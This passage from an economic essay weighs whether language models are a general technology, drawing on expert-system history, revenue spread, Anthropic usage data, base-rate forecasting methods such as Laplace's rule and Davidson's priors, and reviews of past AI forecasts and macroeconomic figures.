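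The customers also varied widely. Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* lists the CIA, Goldman Sachs and the Cleveland Clinic, which wanted help with counterterrorism, insider-trading detection and databases respectively. Common sense was sometimes useful in this work. Cyc flagged one possible case of insider dealing because an organisational chart showed that two people had once sat next to each other, and Cyc had a rule that people who sit together know each other.

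But the staff had to prepare Cyc for each customer. *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (MIT Technology Review, 2016) describes how they interviewed specialists and read company documents, which Lenat said usually took 6 to 18 months. A second application for the same company went much faster, because Cycorp already had a description of the customer's databases and procedures. Some knowledge also carried over between fields. Work for the Cleveland Clinic required a rule that pressure builds up behind a pinch in a pipe, and Lenat wanted his staff to write it in a form that would also work for oil wells. A general system needs this kind of transfer, but in Cyc a person had to arrange it.

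### Cheque readers and fraud detectors

Yann LeCun counts the 1980s revival of neural networks among AI's disappointments, although he helped build one of its most useful products. At AT&T's Bell Laboratories, he and his colleagues trained a network to read handwritten digits. NCR, the cash-machine maker, put it into cheque-reading machines in 1996, and by 1998 these were reading several million cheques a day. HNC Software's Falcon, launched in 1992, learned from past card transactions which new ones were probably fraudulent. Fair Isaac, the credit-score company, bought HNC in 2002 for about $810 million.

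The cheque reader and Falcon were good businesses, but they did not look like the start of a new economy. Nor were they general, since one only read cheques and the other only detected fraud. A forecaster in 1996 who used either commercial success or general intelligence as a yardstick would have passed over both.

Yet these programs learned in essentially the same way as language models. The program repeatedly makes a guess, compares it with the right answer, and slightly adjusts each connection strength to reduce the error. LeCun's cheque reader had about 60,000 connection strengths. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion, about three million times as many.

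The training method was the part that later became general, and neither yardstick measures it. EMYCIN's inference engine was also a general method, but adding a new field required a specialist to explain how he reached his decisions. To train a neural network to detect fraud, a bank instead needed a large file of old transactions marked "fraud" or "not fraud" and enough computing power, which was quickly getting cheaper.

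A lot of this is hindsight. Other learning methods of the 1990s had the same advantage. One of them, the support vector machine, recognized digits about as well as LeCun's networks, and by 2000 many researchers preferred it. Someone who had looked at methods instead of sales would have had several candidates and no easy way to choose among them.

### Adverts and recommendations

The largest sums anyone has earned with the help of AI come from narrow systems. Search engines and social networks use trained models to predict how likely each person is to click on each advert. Suppose a shoe shop will pay $2 per click and a bakery 50 cents. If the model predicts a 1 percent chance that the user will click on the shoe advert and a 5 percent chance for the bakery's, the shoe advert is worth 2 cents each time it appears and the bakery's 2.5 cents, so the bakery gets the space.

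Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported $264.6 billion of advertising revenue for 2024, and Meta reported $160.6 billion. Together that is about four times the combined yearly revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI at the pace of the September 2026 quarter. People don't take this as evidence that a model for ranking adverts will soon learn an unrelated subject such as tax law. The revenue is large because the system repeats one small decision billions of times a day. If an improvement to Alphabet's model raised clicks by 1 percent, it could be worth more than $2 billion a year without the system being able to do anything new.

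Most of this money pays for people's attention, so it is also unclear how much of it to credit to AI. Recommendations have the same problem. Two Netflix executives estimated in 2015 that personalisation and recommendations saved the company more than $1 billion a year by persuading subscribers to stay, but that saving could not be observed directly.

Advertising contributed to general AI by paying for research. In 2017, when most of Google's income came from adverts, its researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. A forecaster could therefore reasonably count revenue from narrow systems as part of the budget for general ones.

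OpenAI has begun selling adverts in ChatGPT that businesses pay for by the click, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Codex Helps Drive Nearly $6 Billion Quarter*. Like Google's advertising revenue, this revenue will depend mainly on the size of the audience, so it is weaker evidence of what OpenAI's models can do than revenue from subscriptions or usage fees.

### GPT-3 before ChatGPT

By contrast, when OpenAI opened GPT-3 to paying developers in 2020, they could use one model to translate a paragraph, summarise a contract, answer a quiz question or write a few lines of code. They only had to describe the task in words or supply a few examples. The model often did these things badly, but no earlier commercial product could attempt so many tasks without separate programming or training for each.

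Brookhart, Huang and Patel (2026), in *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B*, describe commercial use of language models in early 2021 as practically zero. GPT-3 earned at most tens of millions of dollars a year, according to You and Bye. That was not much more than the $10 million to $20 million a year that Syntelligence, a seller of expert systems for assessing business loans and insurance, took in during the late 1980s.

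Sales took off only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The first version ran on a descendant of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. It covered much the same range of subjects as GPT-3, but ordinary people could use it without writing a careful prompt. GPT-4, which was clearly more capable, followed a few months later, so it is impossible to tell how much of the growth in sales came from ease of use rather than a better model.

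Customers pay for work they can use, so a system that does many tasks, but none quite well enough, may earn nothing. Low revenue is therefore poor evidence that a system is narrow. A forecaster who looked only at sales, for example, would have noticed GPT-3's breadth about three years late.

### What each new field costs

Total revenue was large for the narrow advertising systems and small for the much broader GPT-3. How revenue grows is a better guide to general competence than the total, because growth depends on what a seller has to do to enter a new field.

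Syntelligence shows how hard it was for builders of expert systems to apply their work in one field to another. Its founders included Peter Hart and Richard Duda, who had worked on PROSPECTOR, a program for finding minerals. They thought they could simply rewrite PROSPECTOR for lending, since both lending and prospecting involve weighing uncertain evidence. In Hart's words, they were "very naïve". They had to invent a new system, which took many years longer than they had expected. The company did become profitable, with thousands of users in four countries and licences at $1 million to $3 million each, but ten years of experience with mineral exploration had given it little of what it needed to assess loans.

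Suppose an expert-system company spends $2 million on interviews, rules and testing for each new field. A language-model company spends $200 million to train a model, then $100,000 per field to test it and find customers.

| Fields served | Cost with expert systems | Cost with one language model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 million | $200.1 million |
| 10 | $20 million | $201 million |
| 100 | $200 million | $210 million |
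| 1,000 | $2 billion | $300 million |

In one field the language model is a terrible investment. At about 105 fields the costs are equal, and beyond that the expert-system company falls further behind with each addition. It can still grow, but only by hiring more people to build more systems. The language-model company can sell the same product to a thousand professions. (Real models cost far more to train than this, and their owners keep replacing them, which moves the crossing point but not the shape of the comparison.)

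The spread of revenue across unrelated tasks is therefore better evidence of generality than total revenue. Economists who study market concentration measure spread by squaring each share, adding the squares, and dividing 1 by the sum. Applied to each field's share of revenue, this gives 1 for revenue from a single field, 2 for an even split between two fields, and only about 1.2 for a split of 90 to 10, because the second field contributes so little. XCON, which did one job for one company, would score 1 however much it saved.

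Sales across many fields can also mislead. Spreadsheet programs sell to nearly every profession, as expert-system shells did, but in both cases the customer supplies the knowledge. Cycorp's revenue came from hospitals, banks and intelligence agencies, but its staff prepared the system for each. Such sales are evidence of general competence only if one product supplies most of the competence itself and the seller has done little special work for each field.

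Language models may not meet the second condition. AI companies now pay doctors, lawyers and programmers to write and grade training tasks, often through recruiting firms such as Mercor. This looks a lot like knowledge engineering, although the model learns from examples instead of storing rules. If a model became useful to accountants only after thousands of accountants had written exercises for it, the last column of the table would start to resemble the one beside it. Outsiders cannot see how the companies divide this spending between fields, which is one of the larger gaps in the argument.

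### What people use language models for

No large vendor publishes its revenue by type of work. The best substitute is Anthropic's regular study of how people use its Claude models, in which software sorts a sample of conversations into the tasks that the US government lists for each occupation. Anthropic (2026) found more than 3,000 different work tasks in November 2025, but tasks from computer and mathematical occupations, mostly coding, made up 34 percent of conversations on Claude.ai, the company's chat service. They made up 46 percent of traffic on its API, through which businesses connect Claude to their own software. One task, correcting errors in software, accounted for 6 percent of chat use and 10 percent of API records.

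The next largest group on Claude.ai was education, with 15 percent. These two figures put the spread score across the 22 broad occupational groups between 4.8 and 6.6, depending on how the remaining 51 percent was divided. Claude's use in late 2025 was therefore about as varied as if five or six fields had shared it equally. This was far more varied than the use of any expert system, but far less than an even spread over the economy. According to Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), computing occupations accounted for about 30 percent of use by spring 2026 but only 4 percent of American jobs. Occupations that involve physical work were underrepresented.

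Among conversations for work, those that build an app use more than three times as many tokens (the small chunks of text that models process) as the median, while a typical explanation uses about a fifth of the median. Customers who pay by usage pay by the token, so a conversation that builds an app may bring in 15 times as much revenue as an explanation. Code must therefore make up a larger share of revenue than of conversations.

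Figures from February 2026 allow a rough estimate of coding's share of Anthropic's revenue. In that month Anthropic (2026) put the run rate of Claude Code, its coding agent, at more than $2.5 billion. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) gives the company's total run rate as $14 billion, so Claude Code brought in about 18 percent. Other firms also build coding tools on Claude and pay through the API. If 46 percent of the remaining revenue came from coding as well, coding's total share would be about 56 percent. The true share was probably between these figures, and probably nearer the upper one, but it could have been higher because coding uses so many tokens.

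### The objection that this is a coding product

A sceptic can therefore say that generative AI is a narrow success on a huge scale. Coding is unusually well suited to today's training methods. The internet has an enormous amount of code, and a computer can run a program and check whether it works, so a model can practise with very little human help. The buyers are also people who like new software. Coding resembles XCON's task, which also had clear limits and checkable answers. On this view, the other uses are like GPT-3 in 2021, broad but hardly worth paying for, and revenue will level off once every programmer has an agent.

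Financial analysts also worry about Anthropic's reliance on coding. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) credits Claude Code with 54 percent of the market for coding tools in large companies, which is a strength only while that market grows. VentureBeat's *Anthropic revenue tied to two customers as AI pricing war threatens margins* warned of the company's dependence on coding partners such as GitHub, whose owner, Microsoft, had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

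Anthropic's annualized revenue in the September 2026 quarter was $68 billion. Even if coding made up four-fifths of it, the rest would be nearly $14 billion, about 60 times the 1985 sales of expert systems in today's money. The same models earned that money, without a separate system for each profession. A narrow coding product would not earn that much outside coding.

Coding also covers many kinds of work, so it is misleading to treat it as one narrow task. A biologist who asks Claude Code to clean up and plot the results of an experiment is paying for data analysis, though the agent does it by writing a program. Data analysis accounted for 48.1 percent of researchers' Claude Code sessions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026). Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000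 Claude Code sessions, found that people from every major occupation succeeded at coding tasks. Nilsson's "habile" systems were supposed to work like this, by operating other software. But figures sorted by task may well count the biologist's session as computing, so they could overstate how much of Claude's work is for programmers.

Anthropic has also argued that concentrated use is normal at first, because firms adopt an important technology for a few tasks and later find wider uses. On this view, heavy use for coding in 2025 would be the usual early stage. But products that stay narrow also begin with a few tasks. How use changes later is more informative, and the record so far is mixed.

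The ten most common tasks on Claude.ai fell from 24 percent of use in November 2025 to 19 percent in February 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*. This may overstate how far use has spread across tasks, because Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) attributes part of the fall to programmers moving from the chat service to Claude Code, whose traffic appears under the API. Another part came from a change in users and their topics, as coursework fell from 19 to 12 percent of conversations and personal use rose from 35 to 42 percent. Coding's share of API use grew. The combined share of the top ten API tasks did not, but only because Claude Code splits a job into many small requests that are classified as different tasks.

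Anthropic's Cowork, an agent for general office work, is better evidence of spreading beyond software because it is made for people who do not write code. In a sample of 1.2 million sessions from May 2026, covering more than 600,000 organisations, about half the use was business operations and writing, such as reports, checklists and presentations, and only a small part was software development, according to The Decoder's *Claude Cowork's biggest use case is the mundane office work*. Anthropic has not said how much Cowork earns, so it could be popular and still bring in little revenue.

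PitchBook estimates that Anthropic's existing business customers spend about 40 percent more each year, and Anthropic says that companies that start with one use later add others. But the uses it lists are its own products, namely the API, Claude Code and its workplace service, so a bank that added Claude Code to an API contract might be buying more programming in a different form.

You and Bye leave open whether growth will spread beyond coding. Office and administrative work is a good test, because no automatic check can show whether a model has handled a customer's complaint well. Such work's share of API traffic rose by three percentage points between August and November 2025, to 13 percent. If that share kept rising while coding revenue also grew, the narrow-product explanation would become hard to defend. If it stalled near 13 percent while coding sales levelled off, generative AI would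 look much more like the advertising business.

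## How the choice of yardstick changes a forecast

A forecaster who has decided how closely generative AI resembles the advertising business still has to turn that judgement into a probability. Forecasters usually start with how often similar things have happened before, so the result depends on what they count as similar.

### The reference class problem

Any event belongs to many reference classes, and their base rates can differ. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The family with the new kitchen faced a mild version of it, since the rate for all of the firm's kitchens differed from the rate for those where the pipes had to move. A narrower class may fit the event more closely, but it contains fewer cases. If the family also limited the class to winter jobs in houses as old as theirs, they would soon have only one kitchen left to compare, or none.

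Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that versions of the reference class problem affect several theories of probability, including some that treat probabilities as degrees of belief. People often treat it as a flaw only in the theory that defines a probability as how frequently something happens in a series of cases. Hájek proposes treating every probability as conditional. Language models would then have one chance of leading to transformative AI given that they are an AI paradigm, another given that they are a general-purpose technology, and so on, but no single chance overall. He concedes that someone who has to act must still choose which condition to rely on.

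### Laplace's rule with a handful of paradigms

With only a few past cases, a simple fraction gives silly answers. If two earlier paradigms failed to lead to transformative AI, the success rate is 0 out of 2, which would make success impossible. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule that avoids this:

probability that the next trial succeeds = (successes + 1) / (trials + 2)

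The rule works as if the forecaster had seen one success and one failure before collecting any data, so with no data it gives a probability of 1/2.

| Past AI paradigms counted | Failures | Chance for the next one |
|---|---|---|
| Early problem-solving programs and the perceptron | 2 | 1/4, or 25% |
| The same, plus expert systems | 3 | 1/5, or 20% |
| The same, plus the neural networks of the 1980s and the statistical methods of the 1990s | 5 | 1/7, or 14% |

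People have argued for more than 30 years about whether expert systems failed. Counting them as a failure lowers the estimate from 25 to 20 percent. With the longer list, leaving them out would raise the estimate from 14 to 17 percent.

Under the commercial yardstick, one success in three trials gives the next paradigm a 2/5, or 40 percent, chance of success by Laplace's rule of succession. But success here means only making money, and Anthropic's accounts already show whether language models do that.

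Changing the class can matter far more. Steam power, railways, electricity, the internal combustion engine, the computer and the internet often appear on lists of general-purpose technologies. The rule gives very different answers depending on what the forecaster asks about these six.

| Question about each technology | Successes out of 6 | Chance for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Did it eventually spread through most of the economy? | 6 | 7/8, or 88% |
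| Did it eventually change the economy and society about as much as the Industrial Revolution? | 1 (steam) | 2/8, or 25% |
| Did it do so within 20 years of first going on sale? | 0 | 1/8, or 13% |

The first answer is nearly useless because a technology has to spread widely to get onto such a list, which is why airships are not on it. The second depends on whether electricity should also count. Counting it would raise the estimate to 38 percent.

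A forecaster could also use products that earned a certain share of GDP. Suppose 20 products once earned their sellers 0.3 percent of US GDP, roughly what Anthropic and OpenAI take in now, and four of them later reached 3 percent. Laplace's rule gives 5/22, or 23 percent, but only for AI sales reaching 3 percent of GDP. The chance of transformative AI requires a second estimate. If one in ten products of that size changed the economy as much as steam did, the combined chance is about 2 percent. Two forecasters could therefore agree on all the facts while one quotes 23 percent and the other 2 percent.

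Laplace's rule also assumes that every trial has the same chance of success and that one result has no influence on the next. But AI paradigms do influence one another. Language models, for example, descend from the perceptron. The rule also assumes that each trial has ended in a clear success or failure, and that before any data come in, every chance of success from 0 to 100 percent is equally plausible.

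With so few cases, that last assumption strongly affects the estimate. After two failures, half of the four observations in the formula are imaginary. Another standard starting point, the Jeffreys prior, adds only half a success and half a failure, which lowers the estimate after two failures from 25 percent to 17. This choice, which hardly anyone argues about, moves the estimate by eight points, more than the verdict on expert systems does. Even if Laplace's assumptions are right, three failures leave the true chance very uncertain, with a 90 percent probability that it lies between 1 and 53 percent.

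The answer has no date attached, either. A 20 percent chance that the present paradigm leads to transformative AI could mean 2030 or 2130.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

A forecaster who counts years instead of paradigms can estimate a date. Davidson (2021) did this for Open Philanthropy in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*. He defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and who learns only three things each year: how many researchers the field has, how much computing power it has, and whether it has built AGI. Davidson asked what probability this person should give to AGI by 2036.

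If each year is a trial, there had been 64 failures by the end of 2020. Laplace's rule then gives a 1/66 chance of success in 2021 and a 20 percent chance by the end of 2036. But the same rule would have given the Dartmouth researchers a 50 percent chance of success in their first year and 91 percent within ten. If each month is a trial instead, the ten-year figure rises to 99 percent.

Davidson replaced the 1/2 for the first trial with a lower number, which he called the first-trial probability. It represents how hard AGI looked before anyone tried. If it is 1/m, then after N failed years the chance of success in the next year is 1/(N + m). He used four reference classes to choose it:

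| Reference class | What it suggests for AGI by 2036 | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious research field is trying to build | At least 1% | Most |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | At most 9% | Some |
| Other exciting technologies that researchers are working on now | At most 9% | Little |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 6% | Least |

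The research class gives a lower limit on the first-trial probability because science often reaches ambitious goals within decades. Physicists did not know about the strong nuclear force in 1930, but by 1945 they had built an atomic bomb. Davidson thought AGI should be given at least a 5 percent chance of arriving in the first 50 years of research, which implies a first-trial probability of at least about 1/1,000.

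The transformative class sets an upper limit, because Davidson found only two good candidates in 10,000 years, the invention of farming and the Industrial Revolution. He assumed that such events are more likely when technology advances faster, so modern years count for much more than ancient ones. Even so, he preferred a first-trial probability no higher than 1/100.

The class of current research goals also limits optimism, because if every ambitious project had a good chance of success, there should be many more breakthroughs than there are. The figure for conjectures, about a 1 in 170 chance each year, comes from data on how long mathematicians took to settle them.

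Davidson settled on a first-trial probability of about 1/300. After 64 years without AGI, this gives a 1/364 chance for the next year and about a 4 percent chance by 2036. He then adjusted for the growth in AI researchers, whose number was rising by about 11 percent a year, compared with 4 percent in a typical field. Counting trials by researchers instead of years doubled the estimate to 8 percent, and counting them by computing power raised it to 15 percent. He combined these estimates, with a 10 percent weight on AGI being impossible, and reached a central estimate of 8 percent by 2036, with a range of 1 to 18 percent, and 20 percent by 2100.

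### What past failure is worth

Davidson's most useful result for the argument over expert systems is that past failure lowers an estimate less if the estimate was already low. He gives the example of a traveller who arrives in an unfamiliar country and sees no rain for ten days. If she began by thinking rain was 50 percent likely on any day, her estimate falls to 1/12. If she began at 1/50, it falls only to 1/60.

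In the same way, 64 years without AGI should lower the forecast of someone who thought it would be easy much more than that of someone who thought it would take centuries. Davidson concludes in *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, a shorter version for general readers, that the failure so far tends to rule out estimates above 15 percent for the chance of AGI by 2036 but cannot justify one below 5 percent. A lower estimate would require believing from the start that AGI is very hard, or using evidence that his method leaves out.

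He also varied which past failures to count. One version counted only those since 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a human brain first became affordable, which excludes expert systems and everything else before that date. This raises the estimate for 2036 only from 4.2 to 4.8 percent with his preferred first-trial probability, but from 12 to 19 percent with a first-trial probability of 1/50.

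The same holds for counting paradigms. If a forecaster had given the first AI paradigm a one in ten chance instead of Laplace's one in two, the next paradigm's chance after three failures would be 1/13, or 7.7 percent. Leaving expert systems out of the count would make it 1/12, or 8.3 percent.

### Objections to the method

Hájek and Robin Hanson were among Davidson's academic reviewers. Hanson (2020), in *Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, began by contrasting ideal mathematical papers, which state their assumptions at the start, with others that make readers search for them. The first-trial probability matters most in Davidson's model, and he calls his arguments for it fairly weak. He thought others could reasonably choose a number three times higher or lower, perhaps more.

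The model also treats building AGI as a series of independent attempts, each with the same unknown chance of success. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains this assumption with diagrams. Critics have objected that research does not work this way and that there was never a distinct first trial whose chance anyone could estimate. Davidson had tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. These gave much lower chances in the early years, but after a few decades they agreed with his simple model to within a factor of two. This agreement is a fair defence of the arithmetic, but it does not help anyone choose the first-trial probability.

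A single probability also doesn't show how much the forecaster knows. Someone may give heads a 50 percent chance both for a coin they have tossed a thousand times and for a coin of unknown bias, but a gambler would treat the two coins differently. Davidson's 8 percent is much more like the estimate for the second coin, so the range around it matters to anyone deciding how much to prepare.

The biggest limitation is that Davidson's isolated observer is, by design, never told what AI can do. In 2021 Davidson thought this made his near-term estimates too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. By late 2026 the omitted evidence suggests the estimates are too low, because AI has since gone from writing unreliable paragraphs to proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Yet if the observer keeps counting years with a first-trial probability of 1/300, the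 chance of AGI between 2026 and 2036 comes to 2.9 percent, below the original 4 percent, because five more years have passed without AGI and fewer years remain before 2036.

A base rate is a reasonable starting point, but a forecaster in 2026 has to adjust it a lot. The size of the adjustment depends on whether she tracks AI's sales or its abilities, and there is now some record of how well people have predicted each.

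### How forecasts of revenue and ability turned out

The fullest comparison, Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Someone who had assumed that whatever company leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have done well.

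Sales forecasts are hard to compare with test score forecasts because revenue has no upper limit, while a score can't exceed 100 percent. But one table can cover both if it lists when each predicted result arrived.

| Forecast | Expected by | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic reach $90 billion of annualised revenue | End of 2026 | Above $100 billion by July 2026 |
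| *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress: the largest AI company reaches $38 billion | September 2026 | Anthropic passed this by May 2026 |
| Todd: leading AI companies reach $225 billion | End of 2026 | Not reached by the end of November |
| Most forecasters: AI completes tasks of three hours, 80% of the time | End of 2026 | April 2026 |
| Todd: 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | End of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
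| Todd: 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | End of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| AI researchers: AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Most of the revenue forecasts were about four or five months too slow. The forecasts of ability were between eight months and almost 28 years too slow. The slowest was the median answer from more than 1,000 published AI researchers in December 2024. Todd did not do much better, giving AI a 7 percent chance of such a result by the end of 2027.

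Over this period, people predicted revenue better than ability, and they erred in the same direction on both. The exception is Todd's own revenue forecast, which looks too high. Anthropic's and OpenAI's latest run rates total about $131 billion, or about $150 billion under Anthropic's accounting method. Even the larger figure would have to grow by half in a month to reach his forecast.

Forecasts made only a year ahead give a different ranking. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median survey forecasts for the end of 2025 were mostly close. Forecasters expected 40 percent on FrontierMath, and the best model scored 40.7 percent. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, they expected 60 percent, and the best score was 72.6 percent. Their largest error was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where they were 20 points too low.

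Ajeya Cotra, who studied AI timelines at Open Philanthropy, made forecasts for the same period and reviewed them on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Cotra had been too optimistic about every benchmark except FrontierMath and far too pessimistic about revenue, predicting about $17 billion in annualised sales against a reported $30.5 billion. People are usually thought to make the opposite errors, underestimating test scores and overestimating practical usefulness.

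Some of the error in the revenue forecast came from a wrong starting figure. Survey participants were told that AI companies were earning about $4.5 billion a year at the end of 2024, and Cotra forecast almost four times that. A friend of Cotra's later put the true figure at around $6.4 billion. Multiplying that by the same factor would have given about $24 billion, which removes about half the error. AI companies rarely publish comparable accounts, so a revenue forecaster can start from the wrong figure, whereas anyone can look up last year's score on a benchmark.

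For December 2026, Cotra forecast a median of $110 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and the smaller xAI combined, with a one in five chance of less than $60 billion and the same chance of more than $300 billion. (Cotra calls this a fivefold rise, but $110 billion is only 3.6 times $30.5 billion.) By September, OpenAI and Anthropic had passed the median without xAI. The result will probably be a little above the median and well inside the range, which would make this forecast much better than the previous year's.

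Cotra also expected AI to complete 24-hour software tasks about half the time by the end of 2026, slightly less than the 27 hours that METR reported in November.

Todd gives two reasons why his forecasts were too slow. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, and his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also misread how benchmark scores rise. They follow a curve on which going from 2 to 4 percent takes about as much progress as going from 10 to 20. A model still scoring below 10 percent can therefore be only a year or two from a high score, and a forecaster who expects it to gain two points a year will be badly wrong.

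Todd's first reason means that the rows of the table are not independent evidence. One development, the faster trend, made nearly all the forecasts too slow. If progress had returned to its earlier pace, the same people's forecasts might have been too fast on every row. Todd was also reviewing a period when AI was doing unusually well. So the record supports giving recent trends more weight, but adding a fixed correction to every future forecast would be a mistake.

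The State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own predictions, has a longer record. Of 69 forecasts made between 2018 and 2025, it scored 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. That is a respectable result for predictions about specific events in a fast-moving field, but the hit rate doesn't show whether the wrong forecasts overestimated or underestimated the pace of progress.

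By Todd's account, events overall have moved 70 to 90 percent as quickly as in the *AI 2027* scenario, which makes it somewhat too fast but still one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. Its revenue figure, however, was far too low, as buyers paid more than projected for systems that were less capable than projected. A forecaster who inferred ability from revenue alone would have concluded that AI was ahead of the scenario when it was slightly behind.

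### The bet on a crash

Some people expected revenue to fall. In 2025 two users of the Effective Altruism Forum, Remmelt and Marcus, bet on whether the AI market would crash by the end of 2026. Marcus would pay Remmelt $25,000 if it did, and Remmelt would pay Marcus $5,000 if it didn't. The bet is fair if the chance of a crash is about 17 percent. Remmelt put it at about 25 percent and Marcus at about 4 percent, so each expected to gain.

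They defined a crash as at least two of these three events:

- OpenAI's annual revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion.
- Anthropic's annual revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $400 million.
- Nvidia's revenue from data centres falls below $8.5 billion in any quarter up to the end of 2026.

Marcus has effectively won. Anthropic took in $1.4 billion in the September quarter of 2025 alone and OpenAI more than $3 billion, so neither company can meet its condition for either year, and the result no longer depends on Nvidia.

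Remmelt's loss is weak evidence against his actual view. He thought a crash was likely by 2029, not necessarily by 2026, because AI companies were spending too much on data centres for products that were becoming interchangeable. He thought the most plausible crash would hit investment while subscription revenue mostly held up. In that case Nvidia's sales might collapse, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's would not, and only one of the three conditions would be met. The two men chose these companies because their figures were prominent and easy to check, but the bet therefore tested whether customers would disappear. Remmelt's main worry was whether the spending would pay off, and that question is still open, with Anthropic's commitments alone at about $900 billion.

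### GDP and productivity so far

Forecasters who expected little from AI have so far been right about the wider economy. In 2025, Todd agreed with most forecasters that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. Hanson expected this too, and on Overcoming Bias he advised people who want early warning of a huge impact to watch figures like these.

US GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the government's revised estimate of November 25. That is within the 4 to 5 percent that Moll and Imas suggest as a baseline for the next decade or so, but their range is for whole years, and growth varies from quarter to quarter. Some of the growth also came from companies spending on AI. Building a data centre adds to GDP whether or not anyone later does useful work with it, as building railway lines did before the panic of 1873.

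Output per hour of work is a better measure of what users gain. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, it was 2.1 percent higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, a growth rate at the low end of its range over the past two years. If AI were already making American workers much more productive, that rate should be rising.

It is too early for this to count for much against people who expect fast growth. Between the September quarters of 2025 and 2026, the combined annualised sales of Anthropic and OpenAI rose by about $89 billion, or 0.3 percent of US GDP. Not all of that was extra American output, but even if it had been, the effect would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in GDP.

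Suppose a forecaster gives a 30 percent chance that AI will transform the economy within 15 years. She thinks productivity growth as low as 2.1 percent in 2026 was 90 percent likely if Hanson is right and 75 percent likely if the transformation will happen. The new figure should lower her estimate only to about 26 percent.

Company valuations are another way to judge what people expect of AI. A reader commenting on Hanson's post added up the value of OpenAI (about $300 billion at the time), other private AI companies (perhaps $200 billion), and part of the value of firms such as Google and Nvidia. The reader concluded that investors expected AI to be a big deal, but not an industrial revolution packed into ten years. Anthropic alone was worth about $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading in November 2026, so those investors had underestimated it too. Even that is only about 5 percent of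 one year's US GDP, a low price for a company likely to take over a large share of the world's paid work.

Hanson was wrong about OpenAI's revenue, but his forecast for the whole economy has held up so far. If sales kept tripling, as in You and Bye's calculation, that forecast would be tested by about 2029. By then, either productivity statistics would show AI's effect, or customers would be paying AI companies a great deal for little benefit.
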